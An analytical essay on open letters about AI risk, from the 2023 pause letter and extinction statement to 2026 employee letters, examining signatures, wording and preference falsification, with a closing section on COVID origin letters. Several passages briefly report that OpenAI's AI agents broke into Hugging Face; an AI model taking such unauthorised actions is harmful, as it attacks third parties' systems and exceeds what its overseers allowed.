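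The extinction statement still had this problem to some extent. DW noted that its preamble was more than twice as long as the statement. The organisers explained only in the preamble that they wanted to create common knowledge, so many people who could recite the sentence may never have learned why it was so short.

### Signing a letter one disagrees with

The calculation about clauses applies to people who sign only if they accept everything, but many signers are less strict. Suppose that 80 per cent of the same 1,000 experts accept each of five independent clauses, and that each expert signs if she accepts at least three. About 942 will sign, compared with 800 for a single clause. But only 83 per cent of the signers accept any particular clause, which is close to the 80 per cent among all the experts, so a signature is almost no evidence that the signer believes that clause. Only about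 a third of the signers accept the whole text.

Something like this happened with the pause letter. Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, then students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wanted to know why people had signed it. They emailed the first hundred signatories whose addresses were public, along with nearly all the early signatories from MIT. They received 37 contributions from 143 emails and interviewed 21 signatories.

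Almost none of these people had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that anyone else who signed had expected one. Several also rejected the letter's reasoning. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line", and Ricardo Baeza-Yates, who works on AI at Northeastern University, thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. Most did not expect the kind of apocalypse parts of the letter described.

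Vardi's remark is stronger evidence that signatories disagreed with the letter's text than their low hopes of a pause. A scientist who wants a pause can sensibly request one while expecting companies to refuse, but Vardi signed claims that he thought were false or misguided. This was not preference falsification in Kuran's sense, because he does not seem to have signed under social pressure. He valued the letter as the first public statement in which many technology leaders said that AI was too important to leave to the free market.

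The signers who replied all agreed that AI companies were developing the technology too fast. Their reasons included fraudulent emails, propaganda, unemployment and the power of a few large firms, as well as extinction. All 37 could have signed one sentence saying that the companies were moving too fast, and readers would have learned more from it about what these people believed.

This evidence is limited because Struckman and Kupiec wrote the paper for a course, nobody peer-reviewed it, and they acknowledged that their sample was very small and biased. Signers with doubts may have been especially keen to explain themselves. Critics had spent weeks attacking the letter by the time of the interviews, so some signers may have wanted to distance themselves from it. But the people quoted read and approved how the paper represented them, so it is unlikely to have misreported Vardi.

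Struckman and Kupiec's own conclusion supports longer, more specific texts. They praised the Future of Life Institute for making a concrete proposal, which they thought had brought strong minds together and started hundreds of conversations. Journalists can report a definite request, and opponents can attack it. But much of the conversation about the letter was about whether a pause was possible or wise, so people could discuss it at length without learning how many experts feared extinction.

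The blogger Zvi, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, thinks that the pause letter did lasting damage. He declined to sign it but was glad at first that it existed, and he now thinks he was wrong to be glad. He thinks it weakened the effect of the better-worded extinction statement, because opponents spent years mocking anyone worried about advanced AI as someone who had wanted to stop its development in 2023. He doesn't measure how often this happened. Such mockery would still put a worried researcher in a difficult position, since her colleagues would take her raising the subject as support for a policy she might oppose.

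### Thirty words with a demand in them

On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute tried again with a much shorter text, the *Statement on Superintelligence*. In the preamble, the organisers borrowed the phrasing of the extinction statement almost exactly. They too hoped to create common knowledge, in this case of how many experts and well-known people opposed racing to build superintelligence. The signers call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers will do it safely and controllably.

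CBS News' *Many big names in group of unlikely allies seeking ban* reports that the new statement has 30 words, eight more than the 2023 extinction statement. The two differ much more in what signers commit to than in length. Signers of the extinction statement said that a danger deserved attention, while signers of the new one asked governments to forbid a product that several companies were openly trying to build.

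Many people accepted the demand. More than 850 public figures had signed at the launch, as Davies (2025), in *Leading AI, business, and media figures call for a slowdown*, reported. The Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* gives a total of about 65,000 by the end of the month, including eight Nobel laureates and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Hinton, Bengio and Russell, who had all signed the extinction statement, signed this one too. Most of the company heads did not:

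| Company head | Extinction statement, 2023 | Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Signed | Absent at launch |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Signed | Absent at launch |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Signed | Apparently did not sign |
| Mustafa Suleyman, Inflection AI in 2023, Microsoft AI in 2025 | Signed | Absent at launch |
| Emad Mostaque, Stability AI in 2023 | Signed | Signed |
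| Elon Musk, xAI | Did not sign | Absent at launch |

Davies and Futurism's *Steves Unite* report the absences at launch, and *Steves Unite* adds that Musk had signed the same institute's pause letter. The entry for Hassabis is less certain because it rests on an undated essay, *AI company heads should sign the Superintelligence Statement (by their professed values)*, which urges him, Musk and Amodei to sign. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025), a review of AI companies' public statements, lists only one chief executive as having signed the new text, Peng Zhang of the Chinese company Z.ai.

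The missing names do not show that these men had stopped worrying. Altman may have, since the review finds that he went from warning of "lights out for all of us" to predicting in 2025 that superintelligence's arrival would feel "impressive but manageable". But Musk, Hassabis and Amodei had all said that they would slow down if they could, or that they wished for more time. The essay argues that these remarks come very close to the statement, and that the men's insistence that rivals could never coordinate is suspiciously convenient. Amodei later signed a milder text, a July 2026 employee letter asking the American government to help build tools for slowing AI down if necessary (Fortune, 2026).

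A chief executive may therefore have declined to sign because he did not fear superintelligence, because he feared it but thought a ban would fail, or because the ban would have covered his own company's work. Refusals were easier to interpret in 2023. When LeCun declined to sign a sentence about the risk of extinction, the natural explanation was that he did not believe in the risk, and he later called such concerns "complete B.S.". When a text makes only one claim, both signatures and refusals are better evidence of what people think about that claim.

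This is reasonable evidence that minimal wording attracts people whom a demand would put off. The comparison is imperfect, because the two statements came almost two and a half years apart, during which companies raced harder and American politicians became more hostile to talk of safety. Some of these signers might have refused to sign even a bare claim about extinction in 2025. Zvi suggested asking the people who signed in 2023 to reaffirm their sentence, which would have shown who had changed their mind and who only disliked prohibitions.

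### A clause that put off the person it was meant to please

Even a 30-word statement left room for argument about what its signers wanted. Russell, quoted in The Daily Beast, said that the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and would simply require adequate safety measures. Dean Ball, an American policy analyst, thought that any real version of the policy would need a global body with enormous power over AI. Sriram Krishnan, an adviser to the White House, agreed with Ball and called the statement a "Stop AI" letter. Zvi interprets the statement more narrowly. He thinks the signers want to forbid only actions with a substantial chance of directly creating superintelligence, and that most work on AI could continue.

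Zvi quotes Ball as saying during this argument that he would have kept quiet if the text had simply said that people should never build superintelligence. The condition about waiting until it was safe troubled him, because he did not see how existing research could continue under such a rule. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed, replied that he had assumed the organisers added this condition to appeal to people like Ball.

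Zvi doubts that Ball would have stayed silent about a permanent ban. But if Ball was right about himself, the organisers added a clause to win over moderate critics and provoked one of them instead. This is a practical reason to leave out even conciliatory clauses, since drafters are not good at guessing which words will cause trouble.

### A signer who did not mean extinction

Bruce Schneier, a well-known computer security expert, signed the extinction statement and was surprised by the headlines. Two days after its release he wrote, in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, "I actually don't think that AI poses a risk to human extinction." He had focused on the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, and thought AI belonged in the same category and deserved similar effort, which he called "a really low bar". He admitted that he should have paid attention to the word "extinction" and should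 learn not to sign group statements.

Schneier misjudged the text even though it was short and made only one claim, and he had no objection to the organisers' purpose. A single claim can therefore be unclear. Readers can take the sentence to mean that extinction is likely, that it is a small but real possibility, or, as Schneier did, merely that AI deserves about as much effort as pandemics do. People who hold the strongest of these views also accept the weakest. Ann cannot tell which signers hold which view, so she can safely attribute only the weakest to all of them, and she knows that Bob can do no better. It therefore becomes common knowledge only that the signers accept the weakest reading, even if most of them believe much more.

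This limits the protection the list gives a worried researcher. When she cites it, a well-informed colleague can answer that at least one signer doesn't believe in the danger, and that nobody knows how many others agree with him.

Schneier is only one signer, and there may be very few like him. He corrected the record at once under his own name. He quoted three other writers, Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan, who thought that most signers believed runaway AI was some way off and would require an unforeseeable scientific advance. But this was their guess, and a person can take extinction seriously while thinking it is distant. Nobody seems to have questioned the signers of the extinction statement the way Struckman and Kupiec questioned those of the pause letter.

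The organisers could have made the sentence more precise, without making it much longer, by writing that there is at least a 10 per cent chance that AI will cause human extinction or something similarly severe. But only 51 per cent of researchers in the AI Impacts survey of December 2024 gave a figure that high, so the number would have put off about half of them. The list of signatories was broad partly because the wording was vague.

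### Small on Monday and large on Tuesday

Vague wording also lets a signer change position without seeming to. Soares, who urges people to tell politicians what really frightens them, raised this problem in the discussion of his essay on courage. A commenter had said that the people who worked on SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill that the governor vetoed, would happily call it ridiculous that companies faced no constraints to reduce the extreme risks of their work. Soares replied that even this was timid, because people who speak of helping to mitigate extreme risks can treat those risks as tiny on Monday and large on Tuesday, depending on who is listening. He added that if a car were speeding towards a cliff, they would shout at the driver to stop instead of suggesting a conversation about the risks of gravity.

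His criticism partly applies to the extinction statement, whose signers also wrote about "mitigating the risk" and gave neither a probability nor a date. Altman could sign it in 2023 and describe superintelligence as manageable in 2025 without contradicting it. An outsider cannot tell whether he became less worried or had never been very worried. But because the statement used the word "extinction", he is on record as having treated the end of humanity as a serious possibility, and a reporter can still ask him about it.

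Another participant in the discussion gave a good reason for speaking less bluntly than Soares would like. He put the chance of disaster at about 25 per cent and thought some attempts to stop AI would make things much worse. He compared them to the Iranian leftists' campaign against the Shah, which helped bring to power a government they had not wanted. If he called for the whole enterprise to stop, he would be claiming more confidence than he had. His cautious words accurately expressed his uncertainty, so he was not concealing his opinion.

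According to Zvi, Soares signed the Statement on Superintelligence even though he would have written it differently, because he did not want small differences to divide people who agreed on the main point. His complaint about compromise wording therefore seems to concern texts that leave out the main point.

### The text that named no risk

In 2026, about ten civil society organisations made a joint submission to an international consultation on AI. The groups privately took catastrophic risks from AI seriously, and most had already signed a public call for "red lines", limits that AI developers should never cross. Their submission repeatedly referred to unacceptable risks without naming one. It did not mention extinction, loss of control or even cyberattacks, which few officials would have found far-fetched.

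The groups had thought about this carefully. They wanted the submission to gain them access to officials, and they feared that an official who disagreed with them about one named risk would dismiss the whole text. One organisation they had invited to sign pressed them for two weeks to name the risks, then declined and submitted its own text naming them. This account comes from that organisation's head, who had a reason to present his own choice favourably. But he called the other groups thoughtful and their decision defensible, and he admitted that his organisation had sometimes toned down its own public messages.

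Leaving out extinction may have been good tactics for that consultation, but it hid a shared worry instead of revealing it. An official who read the submission saw that ten groups specialising in AI had written about unacceptable risks without mentioning extinction, and she could reasonably conclude that few of them worried about it. If she was privately worried, she would feel more alone than before. The groups knew one another's views from drafting the text together, but they kept that knowledge among themselves.

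None of the groups had to say anything false, so this was closer to self-censorship than to preference falsification, though the distinction would have made little difference to the official.

### A first statement only has to start the conversation

Defenders of vague statements can say that all this asks too much of a short text. The extinction statement was meant partly to "open up discussion", according to its preamble, and Fortune noted at the time that it set no other specific goal. The blogger Scott Alexander defended the Statement on Superintelligence in the same way, arguing that people can first declare what they want, which creates common knowledge that many of them care, and then work out specific plans. Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, gave the example of child labour, saying that campaigners were right to demand a ban before anyone had defined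 "child" or "labour".

Ball replied that restrictions on child labour are far easier to put into practice. This is a fair objection to treating a statement as a policy, but a statement can still start a discussion. A campaigner against child labour could tell her neighbours what practice she objected to without defining it. Similarly, a reader of the extinction statement knows that the subject is human extinction, though she doesn't know how likely the signers think it is. She can ask them, and some will answer. Schneier volunteered his view, and several signers of the 2025 statement published their reasons. Such comments restore some of the detail that a joint sentence leaves out, without requiring signers to endorse each other's comments.

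The ten organisations gave much the same defence when they called their text a door-opener, but for them it is less convincing. An official who invited them to talk would not have known that they wanted to talk about catastrophe, so they would have had to raise it themselves at the meeting, which they had avoided doing in writing. The defence also weakens with each further statement. If people who feared extinction signed one vague text in 2023, another in 2025 and a third in 2026, their listeners could fairly wonder when the discussion would start.

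### Where brevity starts to hide a view

The effect of cutting a clause depends on why the drafters cut it. If they cut it because some signers don't believe it, the shorter text reports the group's views more accurately, as when the Center for AI Safety left out policies on which its signers disagreed. If all the signers believe the clause and the drafters cut it because they fear how others will react, the shorter text hides a shared belief. The ten organisations did this, and so left out the one thing that would have let other worried people know they were not alone.

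Outsiders rarely see the drafts, but they can ask whether someone who did not share the worry would also sign. Suppose that 360 of 1,000 experts fear extinction. If a text names that fear, perhaps 80 per cent of the worried experts and 5 per cent of the others will sign it, which gives 320 signatures, 90 per cent of them from worried experts. If the text refers only to unacceptable risks, perhaps 95 per cent of the worried experts and 85 per cent of the others will sign. That gives 886 signatures, but only 39 per cent are from worried experts, hardly more than their 36 per cent share of all experts. The longer list looks more impressive, but a worried researcher can learn almost nothing from it about how many colleagues share her fear.

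The 2015 open letter on "potential pitfalls" is a real example of the longer list. LeCun was willing to sign it, so Hinton's and Bengio's signatures were no evidence that they feared extinction.

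## How do employees sign when nobody wants to be first?

Somebody has to sign first, however well the letter is worded. An engineer who warns the newspapers about her employer on her own gives her manager one person to blame and reporters one person to question, while colleagues who agree with her can wait to see what happens. If a thousand employees sign a warning together, the company cannot easily dismiss them all. Everyone would therefore rather sign late than first, and a letter that a thousand people would gladly join may never get a signature.

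### Ways to avoid going first

Organisers usually collect names privately and publish them together, as the Center for AI Safety did in 2023, so the public never sees a list with only one name. Somebody still signs first, but only the organisers and the colleagues they approach next know who it was. The statement is almost as strong a signal, because each signer is still publicly accountable for the text under her own name. But readers cannot tell who signed early and who waited until the list looked safe.

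An organiser can also check where a signer works and then publish only "Anonymous" and the name of her employer. This removes most of the risk to her if the organiser keeps her name secret. It also weakens the signal, because worried colleagues learn that someone else there shares their concern but can't cite the signer, ask what she meant or judge how much she knows. Her signature is also weaker evidence of conviction because she risks so little by signing. If the chief executive has signed too, though, an anonymous signer is less likely to be falsifying her preference to get ahead, because he won't know she signed.

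A third device is the assurance contract, in which each person promises to act only if enough others promise the same. Crowdfunding sites use one when they charge backers only if the project reaches its funding target. The organisers of a letter would publish nothing until a set number of people had signed.

In Group B, the ten people from the discussion of Kuran's theory, person 1 speaks and nobody follows, because person 2 waits for two people to speak and persons 3 and 4 wait for three. Suppose an organiser offers all ten a letter that she will publish only if at least four sign. Each of the first four can sign knowing that if the letter appears, at least three others will have signed too. All four sign, and once they are speaking, persons 5 to 9 join one by one.

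The letter would have failed if the organiser had required only three names, because persons 3 and 4 could not have counted on enough company, or if she had required ten, because person 10 never joins. She has to choose the number without observing anyone's threshold. Under the payoffs assumed earlier, persons 7, 8 and 9 do not share the worry, so the four names on the published letter are better evidence of private concern than the nine people who end up speaking.

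The law professor Ian Ayres and his co-author Cait Unkovic studied a related device in *Information Escrows* (2012). An employee harassed by her manager deposits a complaint with a trusted intermediary, who forwards it only if someone else complains about the same man. Neither employee has to go first. Each also writes her complaint without knowing about the other's, so the two support each other better than if the second had followed news of the first. Employees of AI companies could deposit their concerns in the same way, and the intermediary would open them once twenty had arrived. If only nineteen arrived, all nineteen employees would be safe, but they would never learn about one another.

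The organisers of three letters by AI company employees seem to have relied on simpler methods, without a formal trigger.

### Thirteen signers, six without names

In June 2024, current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the signers came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*. Six of the thirteen stayed anonymous, The Hill reported, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

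They had a specific reason to be afraid. Vox had reported the previous month that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI then said it would release former employees from these non-disparagement agreements, but the letter's signers wrote that broad confidentiality agreements still stopped them from voicing their concerns to anyone except the companies responsible.

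The signers asked AI companies to give up agreements that forbid criticism about risks, set up an anonymous way to report concerns, support open criticism, and not retaliate against employees who go public after other channels have failed. In Kuran's terms, these demands would lower the penalty for speaking. The signers were trying to make speaking safer for colleagues who had not yet done so.

Critics wanted the group to describe the dangers. Platformer complained that it called OpenAI reckless without offering many details. A commentary from CASMI, a centre for AI safety research at Northwestern University, called it baffling that people who feared losing control of AI wrote about the paperwork they had signed. The writer contrasted them with the rebels in the film *Spartacus*, who stand up one after another and claim to be the man the Romans are looking for.

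This criticism is a little unfair, because the agreements covered exactly the details that were missing, and an anonymous employee who described a particular incident might have identified herself. But it is right that outsiders learned very little about how dangerous the insiders thought the technology was. They learned mainly that some insiders were afraid to speak and what could happen to them if they did. Employees who signed openly were also easier to single out than the rebels in *Spartacus*, because OpenAI could read their names, whereas the Romans could not tell which rebel to punish once enough of them had stood up.

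### "Where the others stand"

In February 2026, employees of Google and OpenAI published an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*. Anthropic had refused to let the United States Department of Defense use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human oversight. The signers believed the department was asking their employers to accept these uses and trying to make each fear that the other would give in. "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand," they wrote, as quoted in Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026).

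The signatures came quickly. The Decoder counted nearly 50 employees of OpenAI and 175 of Google early on. mr-branding's blog post *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026) reported 93 from OpenAI and 573 from Google by 28 February. The organisers, who said they had no connection to any AI company, confirmed that each signer was a current employee and let signers withhold their names from the public. Confirming employment mattered more than fame because the signers wanted to show what the staff thought.

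The sentence about knowing where others stand fits the theory of common knowledge, but it is only partly right about this case. If Google's leaders want to refuse the contract and would do so if they were sure OpenAI would refuse too, the two companies have a coordination problem, and reliable news about each other could solve it. But if each company would most like to have the contract while the other refuses, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, which common knowledge does not solve. Google's leaders could be certain that OpenAI was going to refuse and still sign, because they would win the business. The employees also revealed only their own positions, while their leaders made the decision.

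Google did sign the contract. A former employee writes in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that senior managers had insisted it would not, and that the final contract had even weaker restrictions than OpenAI's. The first letter may still have made it easier for employees to speak. Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) reported that in late April hundreds of Google's AI researchers signed another letter, which urged the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to keep the company's AI out of classified military work. Many of them may have signed the first letter too, so this shows that employees kept objecting but not that more of them did.

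### More than a thousand insiders

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the largest of the three letters, appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face. Its signers, all employees of AI companies, wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research. They saw a real risk that progress would then outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems, and said that competition kept any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing the work, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

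Some signers gave common knowledge as a reason for signing. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he had signed because the statement would help establish common knowledge that companies might need ways to coordinate. Jeff Klingner, a software engineer at Google, thought coordination would become possible once people in China, the United States and the companies could all see that the others "also think we need to slow this down".

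The organisers combined two of the devices. Employees first passed the text around inside OpenAI and Anthropic and shared it with colleagues at Google DeepMind, according to Business Report's *AI’s race to the future faces a new question*. Bloomberg reported on the petition while it was still circulating and nobody knew how many would sign, so the early signers lost some of the protection of a private list. People could also sign anonymously. akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a plain-text copy of the list from the day of publication, has 867 named and 267 anonymous signers. Almost a quarter were anonymous, compared with nearly half of the much smaller group in 2024.

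Signers could use a pseudonym without trying to hide. An OpenAI employee known online as "roon" said he had signed with his real name, but the organisers thought his pseudonym would be cooler. More people recognised the pseudonym, so it was probably the better signal.

SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signers on the evening of publication. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, put the total at 1,324 on 2 August, so about 86 per cent of the names were on the list on the first day. If one signature led to another, this happened mostly in private or within hours of publication.

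Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces an informal count by Andrew Trask, who searched the page for each company's name and divided the result by the number of its employees on LinkedIn:

| Company | Signatures found | Staff on LinkedIn | Share | Chief executive | Company's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% | Dario Amodei signed | Supported the petition |
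| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% | Sam Altman did not sign | Said the world might one day need to pace AI, and hoped to help develop the tools |
| Google, including DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% | Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, apparently did not sign | Said only that it was committed to developing AI safely and securely |

These shares are rough. A text search also finds company names in the signers' comments, which may be why akrolsmir's copy has slightly fewer signers for each company. Trask's figure for Google's staff is far below the full workforce and seems to cover only DeepMind, but some signers worked elsewhere at Google, so 1.9 per cent is probably too high.

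The order is consistent with the idea that leaders' signatures make it safer for their staff to sign. But Anthropic has long attracted people who worry about AI, so more of its employees might have signed regardless of what Amodei did. Employees at Google DeepMind may also have seen the text later than the others.

About 4 per cent of the staff in Trask's count signed. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind who had also signed *A Right to Warn* under his own name, was glad that this was "consensus across labs". The count does not show consensus, because the other 96 per cent may have disagreed, been afraid or never seen the text. By contrast, in November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter demanding that the board reinstate Altman, whom it had just dismissed. Employees evidently sign in large numbers when the cause is urgent and their boss is on the same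 side, though some may have signed that letter to stay in Altman's favour.

The signatures from Meta are harder to explain this way. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, published an essay on the day the letter appeared. According to Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026), a Chinese report, he argued that preaching AI doom and centralising control was the greater danger. Yet Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist, signed the letter, and akrolsmir's copy lists 62 signers from the company. They may not have known the essay was coming, but they had little reason to think signing would please Zuckerberg. Zhao's name may have reassured junior signers.

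### Could they have said more?

Zvi called the letter masterfully worded. He credited the drafters with asking for preparation instead of immediate action, writing of "pacing" instead of a pause or shutdown, and not spelling out the risk to humanity's existence. An employee could therefore sign even if she thought it too early to slow down, or doubted that AI could kill everyone. Zvi would have gone further, but he thought any clearer text would have had fewer or less important signers.

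Soares, who had also criticised earlier letters for their cautious language, called the statement "decent by the standards of 2024" but said it still played down the risk. Its first sentence says AI could bring a dramatically better future, but this is not guaranteed. He compared this to engineers who disagree about whether a bridge has a 2 per cent or a 90 per cent chance of collapsing, and who begin their joint statement by saying the bridge could greatly improve people's commutes.

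Soares also objected to the phrase "emerging risks". A reader might take it to mean that companies need time to stop their models from breaking into other companies, while a signer might mean that future systems could replace humanity. He suspected that the drafters wanted both readings. Zvi agreed that the ambiguity was deliberate and defended it.

Soares proposed a replacement in which society "may need the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". The words "may need" make this his best argument, because someone who thinks that AI companies will probably never have to stop can still agree that they might. Zvi strongly agreed that people ought to be able to sign such a sentence, but he believed that many fewer people would have signed the letter if it had included the word "stop".

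Zvi's guess is plausible, though nobody tested the two versions on employees. One OpenAI signer wrote that he was "not in favor of stopping" and promised his followers he would fight a permanent pause. Dean Ball, who had attacked the *Statement on Superintelligence* in 2025, had since become head of strategic futures at OpenAI. He said he was proud to have signed a letter that asked only for a plan. His new job may have changed his mind, but the new letter also forbade nothing, so it avoided much of what he had objected to.

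The resulting common understanding was narrower than Klingner hoped for. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that companies must slow down for people to survive. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic wrote that he did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that an attempt to pace AI could do more harm than good, but signed because he thought a planned attempt would be better than an improvised one. Anyone who reads these comments knows that the signers agree on having a way to slow AI development but not on using it. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), Peter Wildeford, who works on AI policy and had talked to many of the signers, said that they did not want a pause.

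About 70 signers had left comments on the first day, which gave a worried colleague something more definite to cite than "emerging risks".

### What the leaders said

Company leaders had begun to say similar things before the letter appeared. On 4 June, Anthropic wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option to slow or pause AI development, while OpenAI argued that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must set the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In July, Hassabis proposed a US-led standards body that would test new models before release. Huxiu adds that he wanted it to be able to slow the whole industry if necessary.

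Altman did not sign the petition, but he told reporters the day after its release that OpenAI had helped shape its language and that he had discussed the need to slow AI development with White House officials (Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*). At about the same time, OpenAI signed a letter organised by Microsoft against restricting openly available models. The two positions are compatible, since a government could slow the most advanced systems and leave others alone. Still, Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) described Altman as trying to take both sides of the debate.

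Agreement on building a brake did not bring agreement on when to use it. In mid-August, Anthropic, whose chief executive had signed the letter, insisted that its safety measures were good enough for it not to slow down. Days later, OpenAI, whose chief executive had not signed, paused some of its work on a model called Astra without waiting for its rivals. Altman wrote that the company had always said it would act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). This does not refute the signers' claim that no company can slow down alone, because a short pause does a company much less harm than falling behind for a year. But it shows that leaders' signatures are a poor guide to what their companies will do next.

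Two signers soon spoke more bluntly than the letter. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September with a warning about human extinction, is on akrolsmir's list, and so is Evan Hubinger, who publicly agreed with him while still working at Anthropic. Hubinger added that the company was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026)). Signing a mild text with a thousand colleagues may have made it easier for them to speak out, although people who are about to speak out are also more likely to sign such a text.

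Earlier that month, state lawmakers had urged the companies to agree on a common framework for pacing their work (New York State Assembly (2026)). The framework could be an assurance contract, in which each company promises to slow down if the others do. Unlike the signers of a letter, the companies would have to keep checking on one another, because each could gain by secretly breaking its promise.

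### A clearer cascade than in 2023?

In some ways, the July letter looks more like a reputational cascade than anything in 2023 did. Employees first circulated it among themselves, prominent colleagues joined, and a thousand people then spoke in public on the same day. The July signers all worked at AI companies, and most had a manager to worry about, whereas the signers of the extinction statement came from many professions.

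But the attack on Hugging Face was also a common shock. Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and Walker Smith, a data engineer at Meta, cited it in his comment on the letter. Anthropic and Hassabis had already spoken in favour of slowing AI if necessary, so the attack cannot explain everything, but it may explain why so many of their employees were ready to join them in the same week.

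The leaders' support also makes the signatures harder to interpret. Once Amodei had signed and Anthropic had endorsed the petition, some of his staff may have felt free to voice a worry, while others may have signed to fit in. The 267 anonymous signers did not have that reason to sign, so their signatures are better evidence of sincere concern. But they cannot reassure colleagues as named signers like Zhao or Schulman can. Some may have stayed anonymous because they signed before the companies endorsed the text, and others because they feared future employers or the public more than their managers.

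The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, a hostile account in a student newspaper, argues that the letter was part of a planned campaign. It notes that two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter, and traces their ties to effective altruism. Their help counts against the idea that employees found one another spontaneously. But someone has to hold a private list and check the signatures, and the organisers' connections don't explain much about why a thousand other people signed. Other critics suspected that the leading companies wanted rules that would protect their position, which could explain an executive's signature better than an anonymous engineer's.

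Some of the signers were not breaking a silence. Nanda had signed publicly in 2024, as had Daniel Ziegler, who had by then left OpenAI and is now at Anthropic. Many others worked on AI safety and discussed the danger as part of their job. The signers who were speaking up for the first time are the more interesting group, but nobody seems to have counted them.

The published list does not show the order in which people signed, but the organisers may have recorded it. They could release hourly totals for each company without naming anyone. If fear of employers held people back, signatures should have risen at Anthropic and OpenAI after the two companies endorsed the letter, and fewer of the new signers should have asked to stay anonymous. Signatures from Google and Meta, which did not endorse it, would provide a comparison.

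## Can an expert statement create a new silence?

In Kuran's model, each camp rewards its own members, and the reward grows with the size of the camp. A list of famous names that makes one side look large therefore makes it safer to agree with that side and riskier to disagree. When more than a thousand employees of AI companies sign the same letter, a colleague who thinks they are wrong would take a greater risk by saying so.

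Suppose five virologists think that a laboratory accident could have started a pandemic. Ana would say so at conferences even if no one else did. Ben will speak if one other person does, Carla if two do, Deng if three do and Eva if four do, so all five speak. Then a group of eminent colleagues calls the idea a conspiracy theory, and each of the five now needs one more person to be speaking. Eva needs five others but has only four, so she stops. Deng now has three but needs four, so he stops too. Carla and Ben follow, and finally Ana, who is no longer willing to speak alone. Nobody has changed their mind, but a newcomer to the field would hear no one mention an accident and would probably assume that everyone had ruled it out.

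### "We speak in one voice"

In February 2020, as COVID-19 spread from the Chinese city of Wuhan, 27 scientists published a letter in the medical journal The Lancet, *Statement in support of the scientists, public health professionals, and medical professionals* (Calisher, Carroll and colleagues, 2020). They praised Chinese researchers for identifying the virus quickly and sharing their results, and condemned "conspiracy theories suggesting that COVID-19 does not have a natural origin". They added "We speak in one voice" and invited readers to sign online, and more than 20,000 people did.

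It was not clear whom the signers were condemning. Some people claimed that scientists had built the virus, while others suspected that a natural bat virus had accidentally infected a laboratory worker. A virologist who suspected such an accident could reasonably think that the letter did not condemn her, since the virus would still have a natural origin, but she could not be sure that her colleagues would read it that way. Three of the signers worked at the Wellcome Trust, a major funder of medical research, one as its director, so anyone hoping for a Wellcome grant had a reason not to voice that suspicion.

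The signers declared no competing interests. Times Higher Education's *Under-fire Lancet admits conflict of interest on lab-leak letter* (2021) reports that the journal added a statement of interests sixteen months later, after critics complained about Peter Daszak, the zoologist who had organised the letter. He had worked with the Wuhan Institute of Virology, the laboratory that many people suspected.

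Daszak emailed a draft of *A Statement in support of the scientists, public health and medical professionals* (2020) to six colleagues on 6 February. Four of them signed, but Ralph Baric and Wang Linfa did not. Readers of the published list could not tell whether the two had declined or the organisers had preferred to leave them off.

### Who had kept quiet?

In May 2021, 18 scientists, including Baric, published a different kind of letter in *Science*, titled *Investigate the origins of COVID-19* (Bloom, Chan and colleagues, 2021). They wrote that an accidental release from a laboratory and a natural jump from animals "both remain viable", and asked for an investigation that would take both seriously.

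Zimmer and Gorman (2021) reported in the New York Times that many of the signers had not spoken out before. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who organised the letter with Jesse Bloom and Alina Chan, said in Stanford Magazine's *Germ Theories* (2021) that the 18 had "largely avoided issuing statements" on the subject. This is weaker evidence of a broken silence than it sounds, because the organisers looked for such people, and Relman wanted signers who had never claimed to know how the pandemic began. A scientist may also stay out of an argument because she has seen too little evidence to form an opinion.

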